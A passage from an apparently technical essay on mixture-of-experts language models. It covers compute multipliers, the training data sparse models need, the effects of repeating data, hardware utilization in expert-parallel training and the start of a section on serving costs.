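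A multiplier of 2 looks about right for the models of the time. Mixtral, from 2023, runs a quarter of its experts, and Tian's formula gives 2.1 for such a design at the 2023 budget. (Mixtral's own experts are larger than any the formula covers, which would probably lower the figure.) Using the sparser design instead would raise the multiplier to about 7.4 and Gundlach's total from 3,360 to about 12,000. That would close most of the remaining gap to 22,000, but it would assume that 2023 models used designs that became common only later. Much of the conflict between the estimates of 2 and 7 arises because they describe different kinds of MoE model.

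The choice between them affects estimates of recent progress more. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), argues that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 amount to less than a factor of 10, excluding the transformer and the correction from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's. Byrnes multiplies factors of up to 3 for MoE, 1.5 for a group of smaller changes and 2 for everything Gundlach's team left out, and describes the result as a quick estimate by a non-expert. If MoE is worth 7 instead of 3, the product is about 21. That is still only about 50% a year, far below the near-tripling each year that Ho's estimate implies.

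Byrnes also explains how a growing multiplier can mislead. In a hypothetical case, developers switch to transformers in 2018 and then change only the size of their training runs, and the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold by 2025. A study that measured progress against the LSTM would report a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those years, even though the algorithms had not changed.

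The measured growth in the efficiency of sparse models depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of MoE models trained with more and more compute. The models' efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but doesn't grow relative to dense transformers, because the multiplier over dense transformers is fixed at 2. If that multiplier grew at Tian's rate instead, and compute rose about fourfold a year, efficiency relative to dense transformers would grow by about 15% a year. A forecaster who adds a growing MoE multiplier to a historical trend in algorithmic efficiency may count part of it twice, since the trend may already include gains of this kind.

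In *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026), the research organization Forethought compares the multipliers of 7 and 20 from the two scaling studies with Gundlach's 2 and concludes that the benefit of MoE probably increases with compute. If so, the share of past progress that depended on the growth of training runs is even larger than Gundlach's team estimated. Forethought seems right that the benefit increases, though the 20 adds little support and the evidence comes mainly from experiments below $10^{21}$ FLOP.

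For current models with many small experts, a multiplier of 5 to 7 at around $10^{22}$ FLOP fits Tian's test and the square-root rule. A multiplier of 2 is too low for these models, and 20 has little support. How fast the multiplier grows with compute is less certain. The evidence is compatible with anything from no growth to about 26% for each tenfold increase in compute, though some growth is more likely than none. At $10^{26}$ FLOP, the multiplier could therefore be anywhere between 5 and 18.

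Forethought draws two policy conclusions from algorithmic gains that depend on scale. Some proposals for slowing AI development would limit the size of the largest training runs, and one would also restrict research on algorithms, because better algorithms gradually weaken any fixed limit. If most gains appear only as compute grows, a limit on compute also slows algorithmic progress, so there is less need to restrict research. Conversely, it would be difficult to hold algorithms back while letting training runs grow, because the advantage of a better algorithm becomes more obvious with every increase in scale.

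The first conclusion holds only partly for sparsity. A limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP would stop growth from larger training runs, but developers could still build sparser models within that limit. By the square-root rule, raising the sparsity ratio from 8 to 30 roughly doubles effective compute without additional training compute.

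## Why sparser models need more training data

With training compute fixed, a model with fewer active parameters can train on more tokens, because each token takes less arithmetic. Shrinking a dense model to train it on more tokens raises the loss once the ratio of tokens to parameters passes the compute-optimal point. In an MoE model, the parameters not used for a given token still store much of what the model learns. Reducing the number of active parameters therefore does less harm, and the compute-optimal balance shifts toward more tokens.

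Under the loss law that Abnar and colleagues fitted, the best dense model at $10^{20}$ FLOP trains on 26 billion tokens, or 41 per parameter. With 90% of the experts idle, the best model at the same compute trains on 42 billion tokens, or about 105 per active parameter. With 98% idle, the ratio rises to about 143 tokens per active parameter.

### Measurements of the best ratio

Tian and colleagues fitted separate laws for the best amount of text in dense models and in an MoE design that runs 7.8% of its experts:

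$$D_{dense} = 15.26\,C^{0.4578}, \qquad D_{MoE} = 5.223\,C^{0.4905}$$

At $3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, the top of their range, the laws give 36 billion tokens for the dense model and 58 billion for the MoE model. The MoE model does 1.6 times less computation per token and is trained on 1.6 times as many tokens, so its ratio of tokens to active parameters is 2.6 times as high.

Abnar's charts of the separate fits for each sparsity level show the best number of active parameters, $N_{active}$, but not the best number of training tokens. With compute $C$ fixed, the number of tokens per active parameter can be calculated as $C/(6N_{active}^2)$. One reading of the charts gives 3 times as many tokens per active parameter as for a dense model at a sparsity ratio of 8, and 6 times as many at a ratio near 30. Because $N_{active}$ is squared, misreading it by 10% changes the result by about 20%.

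| Method | Sparsity | Tokens per active parameter, relative to dense |
|---|---|---|
| Charts | ratio of 8 | × 3 |
| Charts | ratio near 30 | × 6 |
| Fitted loss law | 90% of experts idle | × 2.6 |
| Fitted loss law | 98% of experts idle | × 3.5 |
| Data-allocation laws | 92% of experts idle | × 2.6 |

The estimates agree fairly well for moderately sparse models but not for very sparse ones, where the highest is 6. None of the experiments used more than $10^{21}$ FLOP.

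Developers of the documented open models already train on far more text than any of these ratios require, because they want models that are cheap to run. At DeepSeek-V4-Pro's compute, even 240 tokens per active parameter would require only 20 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek used 33 trillion, so text becomes a constraint only at larger compute budgets.

### The text a larger run would want

Meta's scaling experiments for Llama 3.1 put the best ratio for a dense model at about 40 tokens per parameter. Multiplying by 3 and 6 gives 120 at a sparsity ratio of 8 and 240 near 30. Combining $D = kN_{active}$ with the compute rule gives

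$$D = \sqrt{\frac{kC}{6}}$$

For a budget of $4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, about 100 times what Llama 3.1 took, this means:

| Sparsity ratio | Tokens per active parameter | Training tokens | Active parameters | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 40 | 163 trillion | 4.1 trillion | 4.1 trillion |
| 8 | 120 | 283 trillion | 2.4 trillion | 19 trillion |
| 30 | 240 | 400 trillion | 1.7 trillion | 50 trillion |

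In 2024, Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. The dense model would need about half of that 300 trillion, and the sparsest would need a third more than the full amount. The estimate already accounts for training on the same text several times, so forecasters can't raise it by assuming repetition.

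Estimates of the usable data supply depend heavily on what counts as usable. Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024) estimated that developers could access 40 to 90 trillion tokens of English. It put stored email at 1,200 trillion tokens and stored instant messages at 650 trillion, but these are private. DCLM, an open collection of web pages, starts with 280 trillion raw tokens, and its strict quality filter keeps 2.4% of them, or less than 7 trillion.

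The demand is uncertain too. At $4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, Tian's law for MoE models gives 180 trillion tokens, less than half of the 400 trillion in the table. This extrapolates the law by a factor of more than ten million, so the estimate is hardly better than the table's, but it shows that a shortage at this budget isn't certain. A shortage looks much more likely at $5 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP, where a ratio of 240 requires 1,400 trillion tokens, above the top of Epoch's interval, and even Tian's law gives about 620 trillion.

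If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, sparsity brings this limit forward by only a little over a year. A dense model at 40 tokens per parameter would use up 300 trillion tokens at $1.35 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP, and a sparse one at 240 would do so at a sixth of that compute. The compute multiplier read from the same charts is also about 6 at this sparsity, so on these figures the sparse model reaches the limit with less compute but about the same loss.

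### The growth test with data included

The earlier test of whether capacity can outgrow compute used $N_{total} = r\sqrt{C/(6k)}$ and let the sparsity ratio $r$ rise while tokens per active parameter, $k$, stayed fixed. But if sparser models do best with more text, $k$ has to rise with $r$. From a ratio of 8 to a ratio of 30, $r$ rises 3.75-fold and $k$ doubles, so $k$ grows roughly as $r^{0.52}$. Substituting this gives

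$$N_{total} \propto r\sqrt{\frac{C}{r^{0.52}}} = r^{0.74}\,C^{0.5}$$

For total parameters to rise tenfold with a tenfold increase in compute, $r^{0.74}$ must equal $\sqrt{10}$, so

$$r = 10^{0.5/0.74} \approx 4.7$$

The sparsity ratio must therefore rise by a factor of about 4.7 rather than 3.2. Abnar's fitted loss law implies that $k$ grows more slowly with $r$ in very sparse models, roughly as $r^{0.2}$, which would lower the required factor to 3.6.

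Compute is growing 4.5-fold a year. If the sparsity ratio has to rise 4.7-fold for every tenfold increase in compute, it would have to rise about 2.8-fold a year. Starting from Kimi K3's 27, it would pass 1,000 in less than four years.

### When the text runs short

A developer without enough text can put the spare compute into a larger active model. Abnar's loss law suggests that this raises the loss surprisingly little at first. The table gives predicted losses at $10^{20}$ FLOP when the model sees each token once and its active size is set to use the full budget.

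| Training tokens | Dense | 90% of experts idle | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best amount for each model | 2.588 | 2.364 | 0.224 |
| 26 billion | 2.588 | 2.374 | 0.215 |
| 10 billion | 2.643 | 2.458 | 0.185 |

The sparse model keeps nearly all of its lead when trained on only the 26 billion tokens that suit the dense model. With less than a quarter of its ideal amount of text, it still beats a dense model trained on its own ideal amount. So sparse models need more text only to perform at their best. The gain from sparsity does shrink as the shortage grows, though, and this law may understate how much, because the researchers fitted it to models with plenty of text.

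The other option is to train on the same text more than once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 9 billion parameters and found that up to four passes were almost as good as the same amount of new text. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reports that, in the same experiments, additional passes gave meaningful gains until about 16 passes and stopped helping at around 40.

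Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, studied how to divide compute between more passes and a larger model. They trained hundreds of dense models with up to 1 billion parameters and added a penalty for overfitting to the Chinchilla formula. Its simplest version is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{[U(1+R)]^{\beta}} + P\,R\,\frac{N}{U}$$

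where $U$ is the number of unique tokens and $R$ the number of passes after the first. Repeated tokens still reduce the data penalty, but each pass also adds to the last term, which is larger for big models and small datasets.

Lovelace and colleagues then tested a fuller version of this law against the Chinchilla formula, with 500 million unique tokens and $2 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. The Chinchilla formula, which treats repeated text as new, gave an optimum of 700 million parameters and ten passes over the data. Lovelace's law gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, and the resulting model had a lower perplexity, 17.7 against 20.4. Muennighoff's team had recommended the opposite, smaller models and more passes. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the Chinchilla baseline Muennighoff's team had used, which was fitted to another group's training runs. When they refitted the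 baseline to the runs of Muennighoff's team, the two analyses agreed.

A rough rule that fits these results is to split the data shortfall equally between repeating the text and enlarging the model. At 20 tokens per parameter, the compute budget in that test would train a model of about 400 million parameters on 16 times the available text. The rule gives four passes over the text and a model four times as large, close to the best result in the test, which used three passes and a model roughly five times as large. For the run of $4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP at a sparsity ratio of 30, with 100 trillion unique tokens instead of the desired 400 trillion, the rule gives two passes and twice the active size, or 3.3 trillion active and 100 trillion total parameters. This estimate extrapolates from dense models trained with about a hundred-millionth of the compute.

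If a text shortage pushes developers toward larger active models, total parameters could keep pace with compute more easily. With the supply of text fixed and the shortfall split equally, active size grows as $C^{0.75}$ instead of $C^{0.5}$. A tenfold increase in compute then raises total parameters 5.6-fold at a constant sparsity ratio, so the ratio has to rise only about twofold for total parameters to grow tenfold. However, each added parameter would do less to lower the loss than before the shortage.

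### Repetition in MoE models

Lovelace's penalty depends on the parameter count $N$, which in a sparse model could mean either active or total parameters. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, tested which count matters. They trained dense and MoE models with 80 million to 1 billion active parameters, and up to 8.5 billion in total. They trained each model on 20 tokens per active parameter but varied the share of unique text.

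Dense models got slightly worse with eight passes over the same data, and MoE models with four. The MoE models still outperformed the dense models through 16 passes but fell behind at 32. Repetition hurt sparser models more, and the harm rose with total parameters. It affected a dense model with 200 million parameters about as much as MoE models with 80 million active parameters and 158 to 244 million in total. The pattern was much the same for web pages, code, academic papers and encyclopedia articles, and it held when the models trained on four times as many tokens.

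Jha and colleagues found that a likely reason is that the routers' assignments of text to experts settle early in training. Each expert then gets the same small subset of the text on every pass and can memorize it.

This fits the earlier finding by Li, Xuyang and colleagues that MoE models beat dense ones even on repeated text. They compared models with equal total parameters, which should overfit about equally. Jha's team held active parameters equal, so its MoE models had much more capacity to memorize. A forecast that raises the sparsity ratio at a given compute budget is closer to Jha's comparison.

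Assuming four passes over the data is less safe for such a forecast than for dense models. Larger models also began to overfit after fewer passes, and the 100-trillion-parameter model in the example is more than 10,000 times as large as any that Jha's team tested, so even two passes might do some harm.

Better training methods could relax the limit. With strong dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, Jha's MoE models outperformed dense ones even after 64 passes over the data, though no method fully matched training on unique text. Lovelace's team found that strong weight decay, which pulls parameters toward zero, cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) argues that existing advice on training with scarce data, including Lovelace's, is suboptimal because it keeps training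 settings fixed across scales.

Developers can also relax their quality filters. In Jha's experiments, training on unfiltered web text once gave better results than training on strictly filtered text 32 times. Moderate filtering with fewer repeats would probably work better than either. Mixing in unrepeated text from a similar field also seemed to reduce the harm from repetition.

A different kind of sparsity has the opposite effect. In *When Data Is Scarce*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) removed individual connections from a network and varied which ones were missing during training. Repeated text stayed useful for longer than in dense models, most noticeably with about half of the connections removed. But this isn't conditional computation, because every token passes through the same remaining connections and the removed ones store nothing. The result is therefore not evidence that repeated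 text would stay useful for longer in MoE models.

### Synthetic data, other media and reinforcement learning

Developers can use existing models to write more training text. Synthetic text is most promising in mathematics and programming, where software can check the output and discard mistakes. It is less useful for facts, since a model can't write down facts it never learned. This limitation may matter more for sparse models, whose idle parameters are better at storing facts than at reasoning.

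Images, audio and video could add many trillions of tokens. Transcripts wouldn't help much, since Educating Silicon puts all television and radio archives together at less than 1 trillion tokens. Raw video holds far more data, but the ratios of 120 and 240 come from experiments on text, and a token of video may teach a language model much less than a token of text. A forecaster who treats video and text tokens as equivalent is making a strong assumption.

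Reinforcement learning avoids the problem more directly. The model writes its own attempts at a task and learns from their scores, so the developer needs tasks and a way to grade the attempts rather than a large body of text. Supervised training on reasoning also seems to need little text. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on worked solutions. When trained for 128 passes over 400 examples, the model scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher on difficult mathematics and science questions than when trained for one pass over 51,200 examples. However, the model had already been pretrained, so the result doesn't show that pretraining itself would work with so little data.

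Compute spent on reinforcement learning doesn't increase the need for pretraining text, so forecasters should subtract it before applying the token ratio. If half of the $4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP went to reinforcement learning, the best amount of text at a sparsity ratio of 30 would fall from 400 to 283 trillion tokens, just under Epoch's central estimate.

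## Hardware costs of training sparse models

A compute multiplier of 5 to 7 doesn't cut costs by the same factor, because developers pay for chip-hours, and a chip usually gets through less required arithmetic per hour when it trains a sparse model. If $m$ is the compute multiplier and $U$ is utilization, the saving in chip-hours is

$$\text{hardware saving} = m \times \frac{U_{sparse}}{U_{dense}}$$

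Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, reports that Marin's earlier MoE recipe, for a model with 129 billion parameters, was 6.7 times as fast as its dense recipe in theory but only 3.6 times as fast on Google's TPU v4 chips. The MoE model therefore ran at about 54% (3.6/6.7) of the dense model's utilization. The theoretical speedup probably includes other improvements to the recipe, but the drop from 6.7 to 3.6 comes from the hardware and its software.

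NVIDIA's technical report *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) traces such losses to memory, communication and inefficient arithmetic, and warns that fixing one often makes another worse. For example, a larger batch gives each expert more tokens to process at once but requires more memory and more data transfer between chips.

### Memory for idle parameters

During training, the chips store several numbers for every parameter, whether or not the current token uses it. In a common setup, each parameter takes two bytes for its working value, two for its gradient (how the loss would change with it), four for a more precise master copy, and eight for two running averages that the optimizer Adam keeps. That makes 16 bytes. Wojdyla (2026), in *Expert parallelism at hero scale*, applies this to Marin's largest model:

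$$535 \times 10^{9} \times 16 \text{ bytes} = 8.6 \times 10^{12} \text{ bytes} \approx 7.8 \text{ TiB}$$

One of Marin's B200 chips has 185 GiB of memory, so the model needs at least 44 chips before it has processed any text. A dense model with 23 billion parameters, which does the same arithmetic per token, would fit on two. The intermediate results of the computation, called activations, need memory on top of this. (Marin trained most of its matrices with a different optimizer, Muon, which keeps one running average instead of two, so its own total was probably closer to 6 TiB.)

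Using 44 chips is difficult because they must now exchange data in every layer. The number isn't a problem in itself, since large training runs use hundreds or thousands anyway. Discarding activations and recomputing them later saves memory, but the extra arithmetic doesn't count toward utilization because training doesn't mathematically require it.

### Moving weights or moving tokens

Marin's chips sit in racks of 72, and the project counted on 64 in each rack working at any time. Each chip can send 900 gigabytes a second to others in its rack over NVIDIA's NVLink, but only 50 gigabytes a second between racks. Engineers use the term "scale-up system" for a group of chips linked as closely as those in a rack.

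Marin first planned to use fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP). Each chip stores a slice of every layer, and before computing a layer it gathers the rest of that layer's weights from the other chips. The largest model that fit on one rack this way had 360 billion total parameters and about 23 billion active ones. For a larger model, the chips would have had to gather weights over the slow links between racks.

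Expert parallelism leaves each expert on its own chip and sends the tokens there instead. For each layer, every chip sends about

$$T \times K \times h \times \frac{p-1}{p}$$

numbers, where $T$ is the number of tokens on the chip, $K$ the number of routed experts each token uses, $h$ the length of the list of numbers that represents a token, and $p$ the number of chips that share the experts. The results then make the same trip back. The total number of experts doesn't appear in this formula. Adding idle experts therefore creates no extra traffic as long as they fit in the same rack, whereas with FSDP every added expert is more weight to gather.

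The table estimates the forward-pass traffic for one layer of the 535-billion-parameter model, using Wojdyla's example of 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens per rack. It assumes that routed experts hold 97% of the parameters, as they did in the 360-billion-parameter design, so each expert has about 28 million parameters. Marin compresses tokens to half their length before sending them, and the last row shows the traffic without this compression.

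| | Data per chip | Time within a rack | Time between racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering all expert weights | 22 GB | 24 ms | 430 ms |
| Sending tokens and returning results | 6.4 GB | 7 ms | 130 ms |
| The same, without compression | 13 GB | 14 ms | 260 ms |

At peak speed, the arithmetic in the routed experts would take about 12 milliseconds. Within a rack, software can therefore overlap most of the token traffic with computation. Between racks, the traffic would take about eleven times as long as the arithmetic, so the chips would be idle most of the time.

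Switching to expert parallelism let Marin go from 360 to 535 billion total parameters at about the same active size. Wojdyla reports a utilization of 21.5%. By the square-root rule of thumb, raising the sparsity ratio from about 16 to 23 adds roughly 23% to effective compute. On that estimate, the larger model was worth building only if expert parallelism lowered utilization by less than about a fifth compared with the smaller design.

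*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports that for DeepSeek-V3, whose experts span several groups of closely linked chips, exchanging tokens can take up to 60% of the training time without optimization.

### Small matrices and waiting chips

Chips reach their peak speed only on large matrix multiplications, but routing breaks the work into many small ones. In Marin's model, the average routed expert processes one token in 48. Each small multiplication also takes a fixed time to start, and the chip can sit idle while the main processor issues the next instruction.

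In NVIDIA's measurements, matrix multiplication took about 70% of the running time for the dense Llama 3 405B but under 50% for DeepSeek-V3. Even if the multiplications ran equally fast, that difference would lower utilization by almost 30%. After optimization, sorting the tokens by expert and restoring their order added about 9% to a layer's running time.

Uneven loads cost time too. If one chip receives 20% more tokens than the average, the expert computation takes 20% longer.

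Software can recover much of the loss. NVIDIA's framework trained DeepSeek-V3 at 1,048 trillion FLOP per second on each GB200 chip, about twice Marin's rate on the same type of chip, though part of that lead probably comes from 8-bit arithmetic. That is 42% of the chip's 16-bit peak but only 21% of its 8-bit peak, so a utilization figure means little unless the developer states which peak it uses. The framework reached 1,233 trillion on the newer GB300, and NVIDIA has announced a record of 1,648 trillion for the same model. These are NVIDIA's own benchmarks, and a developer should expect lower rates over a run that lasts months.

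### Choosing a model for a fixed cluster

Most scaling studies ask which model is best for a given number of FLOP. The Amazon study *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, from August 2026, asks which model is best for a given cluster and a given number of days. Its method, MOSAIC, uses what the researchers call deliverable compute:

$$C_{deliverable} = \text{peak speed} \times \text{chips} \times \text{time} \times \text{utilization} \times \text{uptime}$$

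Uptime is the share of the time the cluster spends training rather than saving its progress, recovering from failures or waiting for data. Forecasters use this formula, without the uptime term, to estimate the training compute of closed models. But utilization now depends on the model, so two designs on the same cluster don't have the same compute budget.

The batch size of Marin's run implies that it used 11 racks, or 704 working chips. At a peak of $2.5 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP per second each, these chips could perform $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in the planned 80 days. At 21.5% utilization, they would perform $2.6 \times 10^{24}$. The active-parameter rule gives $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ for the run, which leaves room for only about 5% downtime. The earlier estimate of 19% utilization was a little low because it counted all 768 chips and ignored downtime.

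To predict loss, the Amazon researchers trained about 150 MoE models with 0.1 to 2.7 billion active parameters and up to 79 billion in total, using at most $8.1 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP each. They fitted a formula like that of Abnar and colleagues, with an added term for expert size. To predict utilization, they timed individual operations on B200 chips and searched for the best way to divide each model across the chips. On models with 0.7 to 18 billion active parameters, these predictions were off by 9–13% on average.

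Sparsity here is the share of parameters that a token leaves unused. For a budget of $3.3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, the formula favored the sparsest model allowed, with 98.5% of its parameters unused (a sparsity ratio of 67). This is slightly sparser than any model in the experiments, which went up to 98.1%.

The researchers then considered a cluster of four machines with eight B200s each, available for five days. At peak speed it could perform $3.1 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, so a run of $3.3 \times 10^{21}$ needs a utilization of almost 11%. Models with more than 96% of their parameters unused didn't reach that utilization and couldn't finish in time. When the researchers gave each model only the tokens it could process in five days, a less sparse model had the lowest predicted loss, 0.031 below that of the model with 98.5% unused. On the Chinchilla curve, a gain of that size at this budget would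 take nearly 50% more compute. The comparison is rough because the text differs, and the researchers calculated the 0.031 from their formulas rather than measuring it.

Reaching the lowest loss on a given cluster can mean accepting low hardware utilization. With 256 chips for 20 days, the model with the lowest predicted loss had 96 experts per layer, 14.5 billion active parameters and a sparsity ratio of 23. Its predicted utilization was 12.4%, so it used $1.2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. Another design with 32 larger experts used $1.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP on the same cluster but had a higher predicted loss.

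Training time depended on the size of the experts as well as their number. In a comparison on 512 chips, the sparsest designs took 1.7 times as long per FLOP as the least sparse ones, and designs with the smallest experts took 2.7 times as long as those with the largest. Smaller experts lower the loss for a given number of FLOP, so using a scaling law that ignores hardware leads to choosing the designs that run slowest.

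Across clusters of 128 to 1,024 chips and runs of 10 to 40 days, the best sparsity ratio stayed between about 12 and 27, with no clear trend. The ratio would have to keep rising for total parameters to keep pace with compute. If the Amazon result also held for frontier clusters, a bigger budget alone would give developers no reason to raise the ratio.

### How far the Amazon result can be trusted

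To test their rankings, the researchers trained four larger models, each on more than 200 billion tokens. The table gives utilization relative to the fastest of the four, and expert size as a fraction of the feed-forward network in a dense model of the same width.

| Total parameters | Active parameters | Sparsity ratio | Expert size | Predicted utilization | Measured utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
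| 250 billion | 8.5 billion | 29 | 1/4 | 60% | 84% |
| 126 billion | 5.6 billion | 23 | 1/8 | 50% | 69% |
| 66 billion | 8.5 billion | 8 | 1/4 | 94% | 91% |
| 66 billion | 7.3 billion | 9 | 1/2 | 100% | 100% |

The predicted order was correct. Which model had the lower loss also depended on whether the researchers compared them at equal FLOP or equal hardware time. At equal FLOP, the 126-billion-parameter model had a lower loss than the 250-billion-parameter one for much of training, until the two converged near $10^{22}$ FLOP. At equal hardware time, the larger model reached a lower loss than the smaller one much earlier, because the same chips did 1.2 times as much required arithmetic for it in that time.

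That reversal supports the general method, but it isn't evidence that the best sparsity is intermediate, because the model that did better once hardware time was counted was the sparser of the two. It had larger experts, and the runs mainly confirm that very small experts slow training. The table even suggests that the method overestimates how much sparsity slows training. It predicted that the two sparsest models would run at 50–60% of the top speed, but they ran at 69–84%. The best sparsity ratio on such a cluster may therefore be higher than the study's estimates.

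The exact optimum also depends on the equipment. Amazon's machines link only eight chips closely, compared with 64 working chips in Marin's racks, so tokens reach the slow links sooner. The researchers also left many of NVIDIA's newer optimizations switched off. The search on 256 chips extrapolates the loss formula to about 150 times the compute of the largest run used to fit it, and the recommended designs don't account for uncertainty in the fitted values. The search also considers at most 150 training tokens per active parameter, while most recent open models use several hundred or more. The range of 12 to 27 is therefore best read as the optimum for one cluster with basic software. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen4-Max already exceed it, with ratios of 33 and 34.

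### Compressed tokens and balanced loads

If the links between chips are the bottleneck, sending less data per token eases it. *LatentMoE* (Elango, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposed the compression that Marin uses. Before a token leaves its chip, one matrix shortens the list of numbers that represents it. The experts work on the short version, and another matrix restores the original length after the results return. Marin shortens the list from 6,144 numbers to 3,072. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that the Nemotron 3 models typically shorten it by a factor of four.

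Compression also makes each expert smaller by the same factor, because its matrices have fewer rows or columns. A developer can run the same number of experts with less traffic or, as Elango and colleagues recommend, run proportionally more experts per token, which returns traffic to its original level but improves the model. A forecast that counts both the full cost saving and the full improvement in quality would therefore overstate the gain. The list can also get only so short before it loses information the experts need.

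Elango and colleagues tested the design on models with up to 95 billion parameters and found that it consistently beat ordinary MoE models. However, their cost analysis covers serving rather than training, and the extra matrices take time. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026), a report on a model for text and images, describes a version that halved the length and doubled the number of experts. The arithmetic in the experts stayed about the same and quality improved slightly, but training was noticeably slower. The developers attribute the slowdown to their own implementation rather than the hardware.

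Even with compression, loads remain uneven because popular experts receive more tokens than others. *Multi-Head LatentMoE and Head Parallel* (2026) proposes exchanging data between chips before routing, so that the amount each chip sends doesn't depend on which experts are popular.

A more common approach is to adjust the scores the router uses to pick experts. Amazon's researchers added a bonus to each expert's score. After every training step, the bonus rises for experts that received too few tokens and falls for those that received too many. The bonus affects only which experts run, not how much weight their outputs get, so it interferes less with learning than a penalty in the loss does.

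Marin used a related method called quantile balancing and at first also capped the number of tokens each expert could accept. A cap keeps every chip's workload predictable, but tokens above it skip that expert. Wojdyla reports that the cap dropped 3.4% of token-to-expert assignments. The affected tokens still passed through the shared experts and usually through most of the other experts chosen for them. Dial shows that the project later switched to a token-exchange method that allows uneven amounts.

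Benchmarks can hide the slowdown caused by uneven routing. Ai2, a nonprofit institute, tested its training software Olmo-core 3 on a model with 1.2 trillion parameters, but AI Founders' *Ai2's "Trillion-Parameter" MoE Stack Never Trained a Trillion-Parameter Model* (2026) points out that the test used random, untrained routers. These may well spread tokens more evenly than trained routers, so a real run could be slower.

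The largest documented improvement comes from a European consortium that prepared to train a model with 952 billion total and 32.8 billion active parameters on JUPITER, a public supercomputer in Germany. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) reports that software changes raised training speed from 90 to about 1,300 tokens per second per chip. By the active-parameter rule, and with a peak of about $10^{15}$ FLOP per second per chip, utilization rose from about 2% to 26%.

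Among other changes, the engineers removed most of the optimizer's communication and moved stored activations to the memory of the neighboring main processor, which each chip can reach 36 times as fast as it can reach another machine. The figure of 90 describes untuned software, so the 14-fold gain doesn't measure the cost of sparsity. But it shows that training the same model on the same chips, with the same FLOP per token, can cost 14 times as much if the software is poor.

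### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 in chip-hours

By the active-parameter rule, Llama 3.1 405B took about 11.6 times as much training compute as DeepSeek-V3. Josephson gives 30.84 million chip-hours for Llama and 2.788 million for DeepSeek-V3, a ratio of 11.1. The saving in chip-hours was almost as large as the saving in compute, which seems to suggest that sparsity hardly reduced hardware efficiency.

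Dividing compute by chip-hours gives the average speed of each chip:

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP | $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP |
| Chip-hours | 2.788 million | 30.84 million |
| FLOP per second per chip | $3.3 \times 10^{14}$ | $3.4 \times 10^{14}$ |
| Share of 16-bit peak | 33% | 35% |
| Share of 8-bit peak | 17% | – |

DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which these chips process up to twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers Meta used. Its chips could therefore have run much faster than Meta's, but they ran slightly slower. DeepSeek used between 17% and 33% of the speed available to it, depending on how much of the work ran in 8 bits. Training a sparse model probably used the hardware less efficiently, but the lower precision hid the loss.

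The chips bias the comparison the other way. Meta used NVIDIA's H100, while DeepSeek used the H800, a version NVIDIA made for the Chinese market under US export controls. The H800 does arithmetic about as fast but has slower links to other chips, and MoE models depend on those links. On H100s, DeepSeek-V3 might have needed fewer hours. Without a run that changes only one of these factors, the comparison can't separate the effect of sparsity from the effects of precision and slower links.

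The factor of 11 does not measure how much compute sparsity saves at equal quality, either. The square-root rule gives DeepSeek-V3, which has a sparsity ratio of 18, a compute multiplier of about 4.6. If the two models are equally good, the remaining factor of about 2.5 must come from other improvements, such as better training data.

DeepSeek priced its chip-hours at two dollars each, which gives the widely quoted cost of 5.6 million dollars. At the same price, Llama's run would have cost about 62 million. DeepSeek's figure covers only the official training of V3. It excludes earlier research and test runs, salaries, data preparation, and the difference between renting chips for one run and owning a cluster all year. The run used DeepSeek's 2,048 chips for about 57 days, but a developer starting from nothing would also have to pay for many more days of experiments to learn what to train.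 Llama's chip-hours exclude the same kinds of cost, so the ratio between the two runs is more useful to a forecaster than either dollar figure.

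## How serving costs limit the total size of a model

A developer trains a model once but pays to run it for every token that users send or receive. Serving a request has two stages. In prefill, the model processes the whole input at once. In decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time, making another pass through all its layers for each one. The chips store intermediate results for earlier tokens in the KV cache, so the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text at every step.

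Processing each token takes about two FLOP per active parameter, plus the computation for attention, while the memory needed to hold the weights depends on total parameters. The chips also have to move weights from memory to their arithmetic units at every decoding step. In a dense model, every request uses all the weights, so one read serves the whole batch of requests being handled together. In an MoE model, different requests use different experts, so the amount read grows with the batch until nearly all the experts are in use.

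### One model at small and large batches

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through these costs for Kimi K2.6, which has 1 trillion total and 32 billion active parameters. At four bits each, its weights take up 500 GB. The hardware in this example is a GB200 NVL72, a rack that links 72 NVIDIA chips, holds 13.4 TB in fast memory and can read 576 TB a second from it.

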